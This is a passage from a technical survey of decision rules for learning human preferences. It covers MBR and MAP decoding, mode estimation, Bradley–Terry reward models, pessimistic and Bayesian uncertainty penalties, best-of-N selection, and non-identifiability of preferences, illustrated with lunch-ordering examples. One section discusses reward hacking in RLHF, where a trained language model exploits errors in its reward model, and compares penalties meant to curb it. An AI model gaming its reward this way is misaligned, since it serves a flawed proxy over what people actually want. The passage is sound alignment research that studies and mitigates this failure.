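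For a model that is not just the observed frequencies, Ichihara and colleagues again add twice the Wasserstein distance to the MAP bound. *Derivation.* This result holds only if the distance between any two different responses is 1, however similar they are. Suppose a person always writes "Curry, please" and the model always writes "A curry for me". The distance between these responses is 0.1, so with many samples the bound approaches 0.2. But the person never uses the model's wording, so the MAP regret is 1.

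### When nobody gives the best response

All these MBR bounds require the best response to be among the candidates. Ichihara and colleagues assume in their analysis that every possible response is a candidate, but the practical rule they describe chooses only among the $n$ samples.

*Derivation.* Suppose a person asks for curry, pasta, salad or soup with probability $\tfrac14$ each, and any two different requests have an agreement of 0. A fifth response, "A bit of everything", has an agreement of $\tfrac12$ with each of the four, but the person never gives it. This fits the inner-product assumption with $d=4$ if the four requests are the standard basis vectors and the fifth response is $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12,\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$. The fifth response has an expected agreement of $\tfrac12$, compared with $\tfrac14$ for each request. A system that chooses among its samples can't choose it, so regret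 stays at $\tfrac14$ for any $n$. With 10,000 samples from the correct distribution, the corresponding published bound would be 0.06.

Choosing only among the sampled responses does not affect MAP decoding, because a response missing from the samples has an observed frequency of zero and would not be chosen anyway. It matters for MBR decoding because the best compromise may be something that people rarely say. *Task-Awareness Improves LLM Generations and Uncertainty* (2026) avoids this restriction by converting the sampled responses into a structured form in which the system can compute the best answer directly. In its experiments, this computed answer did better than the best of the samples.

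### How many samples it takes to find the mode

MAP decoding also requires searching a huge number of possible responses for the most probable one. *Probably Approximately Correct Maximum A Posteriori Inference* (Shorvon, Mallmann-Trenn and Watson, 2026) gives a search method with a guarantee. The method requires that a system can draw samples from the distribution and calculate the exact probability of any sample, which is possible with many language models.

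The algorithm draws responses at random and keeps the most probable one so far, whose probability is $\hat p$. It stops after $(1-\varepsilon)\ln(1/\delta)/\hat p$ draws, or earlier if the total probability of the unseen responses is too small for any of them to be much more probable than the one it has kept. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the response it returns has probability at least $(1-\varepsilon)p^*$, where $p^*$ is the probability of the true mode.

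*Derivation.* Suppose the algorithm reaches the limit on draws with a response that is not good enough, so that $\hat p<(1-\varepsilon)p^*$. It must then have made more than $\ln(1/\delta)/p^*$ draws without finding the mode, and the probability of that is at most

$$(1-p^*)^{\ln(1/\delta)/p^*}\le\delta.$$

Once the method has found a good enough response, its limit on draws is at most $\ln(1/\delta)/p^*$. Shorvon and colleagues also prove that, apart from a small rounding in the formula, no method that uses only random draws can stop sooner with the same guarantee.

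At $\delta=0.05$, the curry example needs at most 15 draws, but the reply this guarantees still agrees poorly with what the person wants. If each word of a 20-word response has probability one half, the whole response has probability $2^{-20}$. If that response is the mode, finding it takes at most about 3.1 million draws. The bound for MBR decoding does not depend on $p^*$, and at 1,000 samples it is 0.17 in both cases.

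Finding a mode can be much easier than proving that it is one. If all responses are equally probable, the first draw is already a mode, but the system would have to search almost the whole list to rule out a more probable response. Shorvon and colleagues show that, for responses made up of $n$ yes-or-no variables, random sampling is practical only if $\log_2(1/p^*)$ grows no faster than the logarithm of $n$.

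A record of human choices gives counts rather than exact probabilities, which makes the most likely response harder to identify. Jain, Nair and colleagues (2021) study this problem in *PAC Mode Estimation using PPR Martingale Confidence Sequences* and find it more efficient to compare outcomes in pairs than to compare each one with all the rest. *Mode Estimation with Partial Feedback* (2024) notes that about $\ln(1/\delta)/p^*$ samples are enough to estimate the mode's probability, $p^*$, to within a constant factor, but that identifying the mode is much harder.

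*Derivation.* The difficulty is the runner-up. If the two most probable responses have probabilities $p_1>p_2$, a Chernoff bound limits the chance that the second appears at least as often as the first in $n$ samples to

$$\big(1-(\sqrt{p_1}-\sqrt{p_2})^2\big)^n.$$

In the curry example, summing this over the eight wordings shows that 294 samples are enough for 95% confidence. Separating a response with probability 0.20 from a single rival with probability 0.19 would require about 23,000 samples by the same formula. With exact probabilities, the limit would still be 15 draws.

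Shorvon and colleagues tested their method on 20 standard datasets with 16 to 500 variables, setting $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ to 0.01 and allowing up to 2.5 million samples. The best version of the method also checks the neighbours of promising answers. With 20% of the variables to fill in and the rest known, it ranked first or joint first on 16 datasets, while the strongest rival, a heuristic called ArgMaxProduct, did so on 15. With half the variables to fill in, it ranked first or joint first on 10 datasets and the heuristic on 18. Starting the search from the heuristic's answer found a more probable one in 40% of trials.

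When the samples run out, the method gives a weaker guarantee. With $M$ draws, the chance that some unseen response has probability above $\hat p/(1-\varepsilon)$ is at most $\big(1-\hat p/(1-\varepsilon)\big)^M$, so the user can accept a larger error to gain confidence. On one dataset the guarantee was only slightly weaker, with $\delta$ rising from 0.01 to 0.011. On another, with 294 variables, the method could guarantee only that its answer had at least 75% of the mode's probability, with a 34% chance of being wrong.

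## Reward models fitted to comparisons

Language-model developers usually show a person two responses at a time rather than a full menu, record which one the person prefers, and fit a reward model to thousands of these answers. The unknowns are now the utilities of the options, and the accuracy of the estimates depends on which options the developers compared and how many answers they collected.

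### The likelihood and the penalty

Suppose each option $y$ has a list $\phi(y)$ of $d$ numerical features, and its utility is the weighted sum $\theta^{\mathsf T}\phi(y)$. For a language model, the features usually come from the last layer of the network. Let $x_i$ be the features of the option the person preferred in comparison $i$ minus those of the option they rejected. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the person gives this answer with probability $\sigma(\theta^{\mathsf T}x_i)$, where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. With a Gaussian prior of variance $1/\lambda$ on each weight, the MAP estimate minimises

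$$\sum_{i=1}^n\ln\big(1+e^{-\theta^{\mathsf T}x_i}\big)+\frac\lambda2\|\theta\|^2.$$

The sum alone gives the maximum-likelihood estimate, and the prior contributes the penalty.

Suppose a person prefers curry to soup in all five comparisons, and each dish's utility has a Gaussian prior with variance 1. Without the prior's penalty, the estimated difference in utility is infinite. With it, the MAP estimate of the difference is 1.63, which implies that the person would choose curry 84% of the time. The posterior mean, computed by numerical integration, is 1.78. It is higher because the posterior density falls more slowly above its peak than below it. If the assistant could also serve a stew worth 1.7 more than soup, the MAP decision would be stew and the posterior decision would be curry. The two rules can therefore disagree about comparisons too, but here only when the stew is worth between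 1.63 and 1.78 more than soup.

### Which pairs the person compared

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, bound the error of the maximum-likelihood estimate $\hat\theta$. Let $\Sigma=\frac1n\sum_i x_ix_i^{\mathsf T}$, and let $B$ limit the length of $\theta$. For any $\lambda>0$, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

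$$\sqrt{(\hat\theta-\theta)^{\mathsf T}(\Sigma+\lambda I)(\hat\theta-\theta)}\le C\sqrt{\frac{d+\ln(1/\delta)}{\gamma^2n}+\lambda B^2},$$

where $C$ is a constant and $I$ is the identity matrix. When $\lambda$ is small, the left side is the root-mean-square error in the utility differences between the pairs in the data. This error falls like $\sqrt{d/n}$, and the number of options doesn't matter unless every option has a feature of its own, in which case $d=K$.

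The factor $\gamma$ is a lower bound on the information in a single comparison. It shrinks exponentially as the range of possible utilities widens, because a comparison gives little information when its answer is easy to predict. For example, comparing two options that differ in utility by 5 gives about 1/38 as much information as comparing two equally good options.

The bound does not cover pairs unlike those in the data. For example, suppose a person makes 900 comparisons among ten dishes of about equal utility. A difference in utility estimated from $m$ direct comparisons has a variance of about $4/m$. If the person compares each dish only with the next one on a list, each of the nine adjacent pairs gets 100 comparisons, and their variances add up. The difference between the first and last dish then has a variance of $9\times4/100=0.36$, or a standard error of 0.6. Spreading the comparisons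 evenly over all 45 pairs lowers the standard error to 0.2, because every other dish provides an indirect comparison. Using all 900 on those two dishes would lower it to 0.07, but would provide no information about the other eight.

### Rankings of several options

Developers can also ask a person to rank $K$ responses at once. Under the Plackett–Luce model, the likelihood of the ranking is the product of the probabilities of picking each response from those not yet ranked. When OpenAI trained the language model InstructGPT on human rankings in 2022, it instead split each ranking into $K(K-1)/2$ pairs and treated them as separate comparisons. Zhu and colleagues prove that the estimates from the pairs and from the full likelihood both converge, and that the full-likelihood estimate has smaller variance in large samples.

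*Derivation.* We can calculate the difference when all the options are equally good. A pick from $m$ remaining options then carries $(m-1)/m$ units of information about the utilities on average, while a comparison of two random options carries half a unit. The picks in a full ranking therefore add up to the equivalent of $2(K-H_K)$ comparisons, where $H_K=1+\frac12+\dots+\frac1K$. The ranking would be worth $\frac{3K(K-1)}{2(K+1)}$ comparisons under the variance formula that Zhu and colleagues give for the shortcut.

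| Options ranked | Pairs in the ranking | Worth in comparisons, full likelihood | Worth in comparisons, split into pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 6 | 3.8 | 3.6 |
| 9 | 36 | 12.3 | 10.8 |

A ranking of nine responses contains 36 pairs but only about a third as much information as 36 separate comparisons. The shortcut of treating the pairs as separate comparisons discards about an eighth of the ranking's information. In simulations with three random features and up to 500 rankings, Zhu and colleagues found that the full likelihood was more accurate than the shortcut, and that the difference was larger with nine options than with four.

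### One mistaken answer about fish pie

Accurate estimates for the pairs in the data do not guarantee a good decision. Zhu and colleagues prove this with an example of four actions, translated here into lunches. A canteen serves soup or fish pie, each with or without a side salad. Fish pie lowers the person's utility by 1 relative to soup, and the salad raises it by 0.1, so the best lunch is soup with salad. The person chooses between fish pie with salad and fish pie without in $n-1$ comparisons, and between plain fish pie and plain soup in only one.

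Under the Bradley–Terry model, the person picks the fish pie in that single comparison with probability $1/(1+e)\approx0.27$. If so, the estimated weight on fish pie is positive and as large as the limits on the weights allow. The system then serves fish pie with salad, which has a regret of 1, and more answers about salad cannot correct the error.

Zhu and colleagues multiply 0.26 by 0.5, a lower limit on the chance that the salad estimate is reasonably accurate, and conclude that the expected regret stays above 0.1. *Derivation.* The factor of 0.5 isn't needed for large $n$, because once the weight on fish pie is positive, each fish pie lunch ranks above the matching soup lunch, whatever the weight on salad. The expected regret therefore approaches 0.27.

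We can derive whether a posterior decision would avoid the mistake. Zhu and colleagues require the weights to sum to zero and the weight vector to have length at most 2. A third weight, on a feature that no lunch has, lets the weights sum to zero. With a uniform prior over the allowed weights, the maximum-likelihood estimate is the MAP estimate. After many answers about salad, its weight is almost certainly close to 0.1, and the weight on fish pie can be anything from −1.46 to 1.36. The table gives the estimates after the mistaken answer.

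| Lunch | True utility | MAP estimate | Posterior mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fish pie with salad | −0.9 | 1.46 | 0.36 |
| Fish pie | −1.0 | 1.36 | 0.26 |
| Soup | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Soup with salad | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The posterior mean is much less extreme but gives the same ranking, so the posterior decision is also fish pie with salad. The decision would change only under a prior on which the person was already likely to dislike fish pie.

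### Pessimism is a third rule

Zhu and colleagues propose a different rule. The system builds a set of weights that contains the true ones with high probability, scores each option by the lowest utility that any weights in the set give it, and picks the option with the highest such score. For a single decision, the score is

$$\hat\theta^{\mathsf T}(\phi(a)-v)-f\sqrt{(\phi(a)-v)^{\mathsf T}(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}(\phi(a)-v)},$$

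where $f$ is the error bound from the previous inequality and $v$ is a reference list of features. Comparisons reveal only differences in utility, so without a suitable reference the penalty could be huge for a feature that all the options share. Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common features in the data.

Utilities here are measured relative to plain soup. One answer in favour of fish pie cannot rule out a strong dislike of it, so its lowest plausible utility stays far below zero. The lowest plausible utility of soup with salad approaches 0.1 as answers about salad accumulate. The pessimistic rule therefore chooses soup with salad, and its regret vanishes at a rate of at most $1/\sqrt n$. In simulations with 10 to 500 comparisons, repeated 100 times at each size, the pessimistic rule's regret fell towards zero, but the maximum-likelihood rule's did not.

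But the example suits pessimism because the data describe the best lunch well. *Derivation.* For another person, whose weight on fish pie is $+1$, the pessimistic rule still serves soup with salad and now always has a regret of 1. The MAP and posterior decisions are wrong only when this person gives the less likely answer.

| Rule, many answers about salad | Dislikes fish pie (weight −1) | Likes fish pie (weight +1) | Average over the uniform prior |
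|---|---|---|---|
| MAP decision | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| Posterior decision | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| Pessimistic rule | 0 | 1.00 | 0.33 |

Pessimism resembles the minimum rule that Armstrong argued against, applied only to the accounts that the data have not ruled out. Its regret bound is therefore multiplied by a measure of how well the comparisons cover the best option. Zhu and colleagues prove that no rule can beat the bound by more than a constant factor over all problems where this measure is below a given level. Whether pessimism is wise depends on whether good options are likely to be familiar. They probably are for a language model whose unfamiliar responses are mostly nonsense.

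### When acting on the estimate is enough

A newer result seems to suggest the opposite. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (Kang, 2026) studies systems that fit a reward model by maximum likelihood and shift a language model towards high-scoring responses, with a penalty for departing from the original model. The method is "greedy" because it uses the current reward estimate without pessimism or deliberate exploration. Kang measures the regret of the highest-scoring response.

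With $n$ comparisons between responses from the original model, the expected regret is at most $Ae^{-cn}$ for some constants $A$ and $c$. Reducing it to $\varepsilon$ therefore takes on the order of $\ln(1/\varepsilon)$ comparisons. If the system instead collects new comparisons as it learns, its total expected regret over any number of rounds stays below a fixed constant.

Kang contrasts these results with a 2025 analysis by Wu and colleagues, in which the total regret of greedy methods grows like $\ln T$ over $T$ rounds and reaching a regret of $\varepsilon$ takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon$ comparisons. Wu and colleagues measure how soon the system learns the right probability for every response, including inferior ones, whereas Kang measures only how soon it ranks the best response first.

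Three assumptions reconcile Kang's theorems with the fish pie:

- The true reward function belongs to the class that the system fits, and this class is compact, which roughly means that a finite list of functions can approximate all of it closely.
- Under every function in the class, the best response to every prompt leads the others by at least a fixed margin.
- The offline comparisons are between responses that the original model generates at random, and the system chooses only among responses that this model can produce. In the online version, the model that generates the responses changes, but the penalty keeps it close enough to the original.

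The third assumption makes the difference for this person because the data include only one comparison between fish pie and soup, too few to cover the choice that matters. *Derivation.* Suppose the canteen drew both lunches in each comparison at random from the four. Half of the comparisons would then set fish pie against soup. After 100 comparisons, the chance of getting the sign of the fish pie weight wrong would be about one in a thousand, by a normal approximation. Learning to include the salad would take longer. After 1,000 comparisons, the system would still have a 15% chance of leaving it out, which would give a regret of 0.1.

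The margin also explains why Kang's rate is faster than the $\sqrt{d/n}$ that Zhu and colleagues prove is unavoidable in the worst case. Their proof uses people whose preferences are weaker the more comparisons there are, like the canteen customer who barely cares which dish of each pair is in stock. A fixed margin excludes such people, which is also why the chance of a wrong action fell exponentially when one action clearly led the others.

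Kang's theorems give little reason to prefer either the MAP or the posterior decision based on rate alone. The offline bound holds for every reward function in the class, so it also holds on average over any prior on the class. The posterior decision has the lowest Bayes regret, so that regret falls at least as fast as the bound.

The bound falls exponentially with the number of comparisons, but the constant $c$ in the exponent can be tiny. For comparisons of two responses, we can derive $c=g^2/\big(128(\ln2+2B)^2\big)$ from Kang's proof, where $B$ now limits the size of the rewards and $g$ measures how much worse a wrong reward function predicts the answers. With $B=1$ and $g=0.01$, the bound halves only every 6.4 million comparisons. In the online version, $g$ is smaller still, and with a moderate penalty the constant bounding total regret is in the tens of billions. That constant also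 excludes the regret from the random responses people see while they answer questions, which the system never stops generating.

Learning was much faster in the simulations. Kang searched through 47 random problems for one with a margin above 0.2, and used a problem with six actions, five-dimensional contexts and a true margin of at least 0.27. In 50 runs at each of three penalty strengths, the regret of the top-ranked action was close to zero well before round 100. In 200 offline runs with up to 1,000 comparisons, an exponential curve fitted the fall in regret better than one proportional to $1/n$ ($R^2$ of 0.875 against 0.656 on a logarithmic scale). These results are consistent with the theorems but don't test the margin assumption, since the fitted class included a reward function under which all the actions tie.

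### Why a Laplace approximation leaves the choice unchanged

Computing the full posterior over a neural network's weights is impractical, so many "Bayesian" reward models use a Laplace approximation. The developer finds the MAP estimate and fits a Gaussian around it, with a covariance that depends on how sharply the log posterior curves at that point:

$$\theta\mid D\;\approx\;N\big(\theta_{\text{MAP}},\,H^{-1}\big).$$

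Here $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the negative log posterior. The average of a linear score under this Gaussian is

$$E\big[\theta^{\mathsf T}\phi(y)\mid D\big]=\theta_{\text{MAP}}^{\mathsf T}\phi(y),$$

which is the score under the MAP estimate. A risk-neutral chooser, who wants the highest expected reward, therefore makes the same choice with the Laplace posterior as with the MAP estimate alone. In the curry example, the Laplace posterior has a mean of 1.63. It leads to the stew, as the MAP estimate does, although the exact posterior favours curry.

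Most networks are not linear in all their weights. In *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2024) approximate the network with a linear function of its weights near the MAP estimate, so the expected reward again equals the MAP reward.

Uncertainty about the reward can affect the choice of response when the aim is to maximise the probability that the person prefers it to a fixed alternative, rather than to maximise expected reward. Suppose one response has an estimated advantage over the alternative of 1 with a standard deviation of 3, and another has an advantage of 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.1. The first has the higher expected reward, but its average probability of winning is about 0.61, compared with 0.69 for the second. This happens because the probability is a curved function of the reward, so its average depends on the spread of the reward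 as well as the mean.

*Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (Hong, Tang and Wang, 2026) separates the estimate from the uncertainty in another way. Its network takes example comparisons and the two responses as input, and outputs a Beta distribution for the probability that the person prefers the first response. The mean of this distribution is the ordinary Bradley–Terry probability, and a second output sets the spread. A chooser who cares only about that probability can ignore the spread once the system has computed the mean.

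The prior does affect the mean during training. With a uniform prior and $N$ example comparisons, the ideal output for a recorded preference is $(1+N/\lambda)/(2+N/\lambda)$, where $\lambda$ is now the strength of the penalty. At $\lambda=1$, this is 0.67 with one example and 0.94 with sixteen. The formula is the posterior mean after $N/\lambda$ picks of the same option, with one imaginary pick added for each option. The network's accuracy on the RM-Bench benchmark rose from 60.5% to 70.8% with more examples, but those examples add information about what the person wants, so the rise doesn't measure the benefit of averaging.

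### Penalising uncertainty

If a Laplace reward model improves a risk-neutral decision, the improvement must come from doing something else with the uncertainty. Yang and colleagues subtract it from the reward:

$$\tilde r(y)=r_{\text{MAP}}(y)-k\,s^2(y),$$

where $s^2(y)$ is the variance of the reward and $k$ is a setting that the developer chooses. They also try subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation, which is close to the pessimistic rule. The posterior decision corresponds to $k=0$. Since the response with the highest correct posterior mean is not overrated on average, a benefit from a positive $k$ suggests that the reward model's scores are not correct posterior means.

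Yang and colleagues used the setup that became standard in this field, in which a large "gold" reward model stands in for the person. It labels the comparisons used to train a smaller model and scores the result. They trained a 70-million-parameter reward model on these labels and sampled 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 prompts. As the system used the MAP reward to choose from more samples, the gold score of its choices eventually fell, and the uncertainty penalty reduced this drop. Averaging several separately trained reward models also did much better than using a single MAP model. Unlike a Laplace approximation, this averaging changes the expected reward.

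A penalty based on uncertainty can only be as good as the uncertainty estimate it uses. *RewardUQ* (2026) compares four ways to estimate uncertainty: a Laplace approximation for the last layer, two kinds of ensemble, and random deletion of parts of the network. The models were trained on three datasets, with about 62,000 to 273,000 comparisons, and tested on the RewardBench benchmark. Each method's score depended on how often it was confidently right and confidently wrong. The Laplace method scored best in most settings but did worse than an ensemble on one dataset. The size of the language model and its earlier training mattered more than the method, and models that started from an existing reward model did especially well.

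*RewardUQ* does not test whether better uncertainty estimates lead to better decisions. Its Laplace method uses a simplified $H$ that gives every comparison a weight of 1. *Derivation.* The correct weight is $\sigma'(\theta^{\mathsf T}x_i)$, which is at most $\frac14$. When the data outweigh the prior, the simplified standard deviation is therefore at most half the correct Laplace value. The developer can partly correct this by using a larger multiplier on the standard deviation. The simplified standard deviation is proportional to the penalty that Zhu and colleagues use, so the "Bayesian" and pessimistic methods subtract the same quantity up to a constant factor.

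### Does the penalty help?

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) compares several penalties used while training a language model to produce high-scoring responses. For each prompt, the algorithm samples a group of responses and makes those with above-average scores more likely. A small error in the average score can be harmless, but an error that puts a bad response above the average makes the model more likely to produce that response.

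Their method, SignCert-PO, asks how much the weights $w$ in the reward model's last layer would have to change to reverse each decision. If $h_j$ lists the features of response $j$, $\bar h$ is the group's average and $A_j=w^{\mathsf T}(h_j-\bar h)$, the smallest such change has length

$$\Delta_j=\frac{|A_j|}{\|h_j-\bar h\|}.$$

The method multiplies the response's influence on training by $1-\epsilon/\Delta_j$, where $\epsilon$ is the size of the errors it guards against. Decisions that a small error could reverse therefore have little influence, and those with $\Delta_j<\epsilon$ push training in the opposite direction. The method doesn't use a posterior, because $\Delta_j$ is computed without the preference data and as if errors in every direction were equally plausible.

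The table gives the percentage of responses that a gold model preferred to a human-written one. The ensemble penalty subtracts the disagreement among three reward models, and AdvPO is a pessimistic method based on a single model.

| Task and language model | Before this training | No penalty | Ensemble penalty | AdvPO | SignCert-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7 | 21.0 | 6.1 | 47.0 | 60.0 |
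| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3 | 66.9 | 59.6 | 58.1 | 66.0 |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2 | 63.6 | 38.1 | 69.1 | 72.0 |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6 | 89.9 | 81.8 | 90.0 | 91.2 |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8 | 26.9 | 38.3 | 36.0 | 48.6 |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9 | 42.3 | 46.9 | 48.6 | 50.8 |

On the instruction task, training without a penalty left both models worse than they started, and every penalty in the table helped. On summaries, the ensemble penalty hurt in all four cases, while AdvPO clearly helped in two and hurt in one. SignCert-PO beat training without a penalty in five of the six cases, though by only 1.3 points in one of them. In the second row, BSPO, which changes how the reward model itself is trained, did best, with 78.3%.

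The ensembles used smaller reward models to keep the total size similar, which may have disadvantaged them. Several results for the ensemble penalty and AdvPO come from single runs. For every method, Ono and colleagues chose the settings that scored best with the gold model, so all the percentages for trained models are probably somewhat optimistic.

The benefit of SignCert-PO over no penalty was largest with the least data, about 116,000 comparisons, and shrank as the data grew, as one would expect if its penalty makes up for errors in the reward model. But SignCert-PO was not enough on its own, because quality collapsed with or without it when Ono and colleagues reduced the usual penalty for straying from the original language model to a tenth of its normal strength.

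### Choosing the best of N responses

A system can also leave the language model unchanged, sample $N$ responses and return the one with the highest reward. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, study this method's regret in terms of *win rate*, the probability that the chosen response beats a fresh one from the same language model. They assume that the reward model usually ranks two random responses correctly. Quality can fall when $N$ is very large, but they prove that with a well-chosen $N$, no other method that uses the same samples and scores does substantially better.

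*Derivation.* Suppose one response in a thousand is terrible but gets the top score, and the reward model ranks all the others correctly. It then ranks 99.8% of random pairs correctly. The best of $N$ is a good response only if none of the $N$ is terrible, so the win rate is close to

$$0.999^N\,\frac{N}{N+1}.$$

This is 90% for $N=10$, peaks at 94% for $N$ near 31, and drops to 37% for $N=1{,}000$. A Laplace posterior would not change these numbers for a risk-neutral chooser, because it leaves the scores unchanged. Sriraman and Block give a variant that penalises responses the original model is unlikely to produce, and prove that its performance does not decline as $N$ grows.

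Huang and colleagues had earlier found that best-of-N is suboptimal even with the best $N$. They measured expected reward instead of win rate, and assumed that the reward model's scores were close to the true rewards on average. Sriraman and Block argue that win rate is closer to what developers measure, since nobody observes the true rewards. But a lost comparison lowers the win rate by the same amount whether the response is slightly worse or disastrous. The win rate would not reflect the penalty of 50 in the fishless caterer example, so a guarantee about win rate is weak protection where some mistakes are much worse than others.

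### Asking better questions

Uncertainty can also improve a decision by guiding which comparisons to collect. Zhu and colleagues suggest asking about the pair whose difference in features the existing data cover worst, which in the canteen is fish pie and soup. We calculate that if the person made eleven such comparisons instead of one, the estimated weight on fish pie would have the sign of the majority answer, and the chance of a mistake would fall from 27% to about 5% for both the MAP and posterior decisions. The ten extra comparisons would help this person more than any amount of averaging over the existing answers.

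Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, use a Laplace approximation to choose which responses to compare. At each step, the language model generates several responses. The system draws one set of weights at random from the Laplace posterior and picks the response that scores best under those weights. A setting $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 controls the choice of the second response. At $\alpha=0$ it is the one whose comparison with the first has the most uncertain outcome, and at $\alpha=1$ it is one with a high predicted score. The standard method compares two random responses.

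The experiment used a small language model with 70 million parameters, and the answers to the questions came from another reward model instead of people. The table shows the percentage of new comparisons that each reward model predicted correctly. Random guessing would get 50%.

| Comparisons used for training | Random pairs | Chosen pairs, average over five values of $\alpha$ | Chosen pairs, best value of $\alpha$ |
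|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 (three runs) | 56.1 | 59.0 | 59.7 |
| 3,500 (one run) | 54.9 | 60.8 | 63.5 |

Choosing the questions helped at every value of $\alpha$ in both experiments. The last column probably overstates the benefit, because Cercola and colleagues picked the best of five settings after seeing the test results. The averages we calculated from their figures suggest a gain of three to six percentage points. Accuracy with random pairs fell slightly when the data grew two and a half times, so a single run is noisy.

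It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from the uncertainty estimate. With 3,500 comparisons, the setting that relied most on uncertainty, $\alpha=0$, had the smallest gain, and the best result came from $\alpha=1$, where uncertainty affects only the choice of the first response. Comparing two strong responses may be more useful than comparing two random ones. The study measured how well the reward model predicted answers but did not test whether a language model trained with it gave better responses.

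## When choices do not settle the preferences, or the model of choice is wrong

Ten more comparisons would probably have stopped the canteen from serving fish pie to someone who dislikes it, but more data does not always help. Different preferences can lead to exactly the same choices, in which case no amount of choice data can distinguish them. If the model that links preferences to choices is wrong, more data can make the system more confident in a mistake.

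### Behaviour that fits any reward

Suppose a person has ordered curry for lunch every day for years. They may like curry best and order what they like best, or they may like it least and have a systematic fault that makes them order what they like least. Both accounts predict curry every day with certainty, so Bayes' rule multiplies their prior probabilities by the same number, and the posterior equals the prior even after a thousand lunches.

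The assistant can serve curry, pasta or a set meal. Curry has a payoff of 1 if the person likes it and −1 if they dislike it, pasta has the reverse, and the set meal has 0.5 either way. Let $w$ be the prior probability that the person likes curry. The MAP decision is curry whenever $w$ is above $\tfrac12$. The posterior decision is curry only when $w$ is above $\tfrac34$, because the expected payoff of curry, $2w-1$, must exceed the set meal's 0.5.

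| Prior probability of liking curry | MAP decision | Expected regret | Posterior decision | Expected regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | Curry | 0.8 | Set meal | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | Curry | 0.2 | Curry | 0.2 |

These numbers are the same after ten lunches as after ten million. If the person dislikes curry, a system that starts at $w=0.9$ has a regret of 2 every day under either rule. At $w=0.6$ the two rules always lead to different actions, whereas they eventually lead to the same action when the choice distribution is identifiable and one action is clearly best.

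Hardly anyone would take the second account seriously. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what that judgement is based on. They describe a person by a reward function and a *planner*, which turns the reward function into behaviour and contains all the person's rationality and biases. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function. To prove this, take the planner that ignores the reward function and always produces that behaviour.

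Observing the person in other environments can distinguish reward functions that predict the same choices in one environment. It does not help with Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, because they assume the system already knows what the person would do in every situation.

*Derivation.* For any payoff function $U$ and its negative $-U$, any action has regret of at least half the full range of $U$ under one of the two. This is because the regret of an action $a$ is $\max U-U(a)$ under $U$ and $U(a)-\min U$ under $-U$, and these add up to $\max U-\min U$. Armstrong and Mindermann take the general form of this result from earlier work by Everitt and colleagues. If the posterior gives $U$ probability $w$ and $-U$ probability $1-w$, the posterior mean reward is $(2w-1)U$, so the MAP and posterior decisions are always the same and averaging gives no protection against this regret.

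Preferring simple explanations does not settle what a person wants. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and a reward together. By this measure, three odd accounts are about as simple as any account that fits the behaviour: the person wants nothing and acts by rote, wants exactly whatever they do, or wants the opposite and always fails. Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward adds only a few bits, so a sensible account and its reversed version have similar lengths.

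Accounts of "similar" complexity can still have very different prior probabilities. *Derivation.* If each extra bit halves an account's prior probability, a difference of ten bits gives odds of about 1,000 to 1. Depending on the programming language, that difference could favour either the true reward or its negative. The three odd accounts are worse for the posterior decision. If $R$ is the reward for doing exactly what the person does, their weighted average is $(w_2-w_3)R$, where $w_2$ is the weight of the account that the person wants what they do and $w_3$ is the weight of the account that they always fail. The system copies the person if $w_2$ is even slightly larger, and does the reverse if $w_3$ is.

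Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that a realistic account is longer than the odd ones, because it has to specify how strongly each bias acts, for example why an irrelevant number shifts what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Judgements of rationality also differ between cultures, between people and even within one person over time, so behaviour alone does not seem to contain the missing information.

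They conclude that anyone who infers preferences needs *normative assumptions*, which are beliefs about what people tend to want and what counts as roughly rational. People agree fairly well about each other's preferences, so they must share some of these assumptions. The noisy-choice model is one such assumption. It fixes $\alpha$ above zero, which rules out a person who picks what they like least. Every regret bound for utilities in the earlier sections depends on this restriction.

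### Payoffs that the data only narrow to a range

Choices usually narrow down a person's preferences without fully determining them, which economists call *partial identification*. *Optimal Decision Rules when Payoffs are Partially Identified* (Christensen, Moon and Schorfheide, 2023) studies decisions where enough data would reveal a list of quantities $P$, but $P$ only restricts the payoff $\theta$ to a range.

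They score an action by $R(a,P)$, its largest regret over the range, and average that score over the posterior for $P$. Under regularity conditions, they prove that the action with the lowest average is optimal in large samples, and that every smooth, positive prior on $P$ leads to the same decisions in the limit. Apart from ties, any rule that behaves differently in large samples is strictly worse by this criterion. The *plug-in* rule, which computes $R(a,P)$ at a single estimate of $P$, can be strictly worse in this way if $R$ has a kink.

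*Derivation.* Suppose the canteen considers replacing a person's usual lunch with laksa, which they have never tried. Let $\theta$ be the value of laksa to them minus the value of the usual lunch. The canteen assumes that laksa is worth at most 0.5 less than ramen, at most 0.5 less than green curry, and at most 0.5 more than pho. From past choices, it estimates the values of ramen and green curry at 0.18 each and of pho at −0.20, again relative to the usual lunch. The errors are independent and Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the prior is flat. The range for $\theta$ is then

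$$\max(P_1,P_2)\le\theta\le P_3,$$

with estimates of −0.32 for both $P_1$ and $P_2$, and 0.30 for $P_3$.

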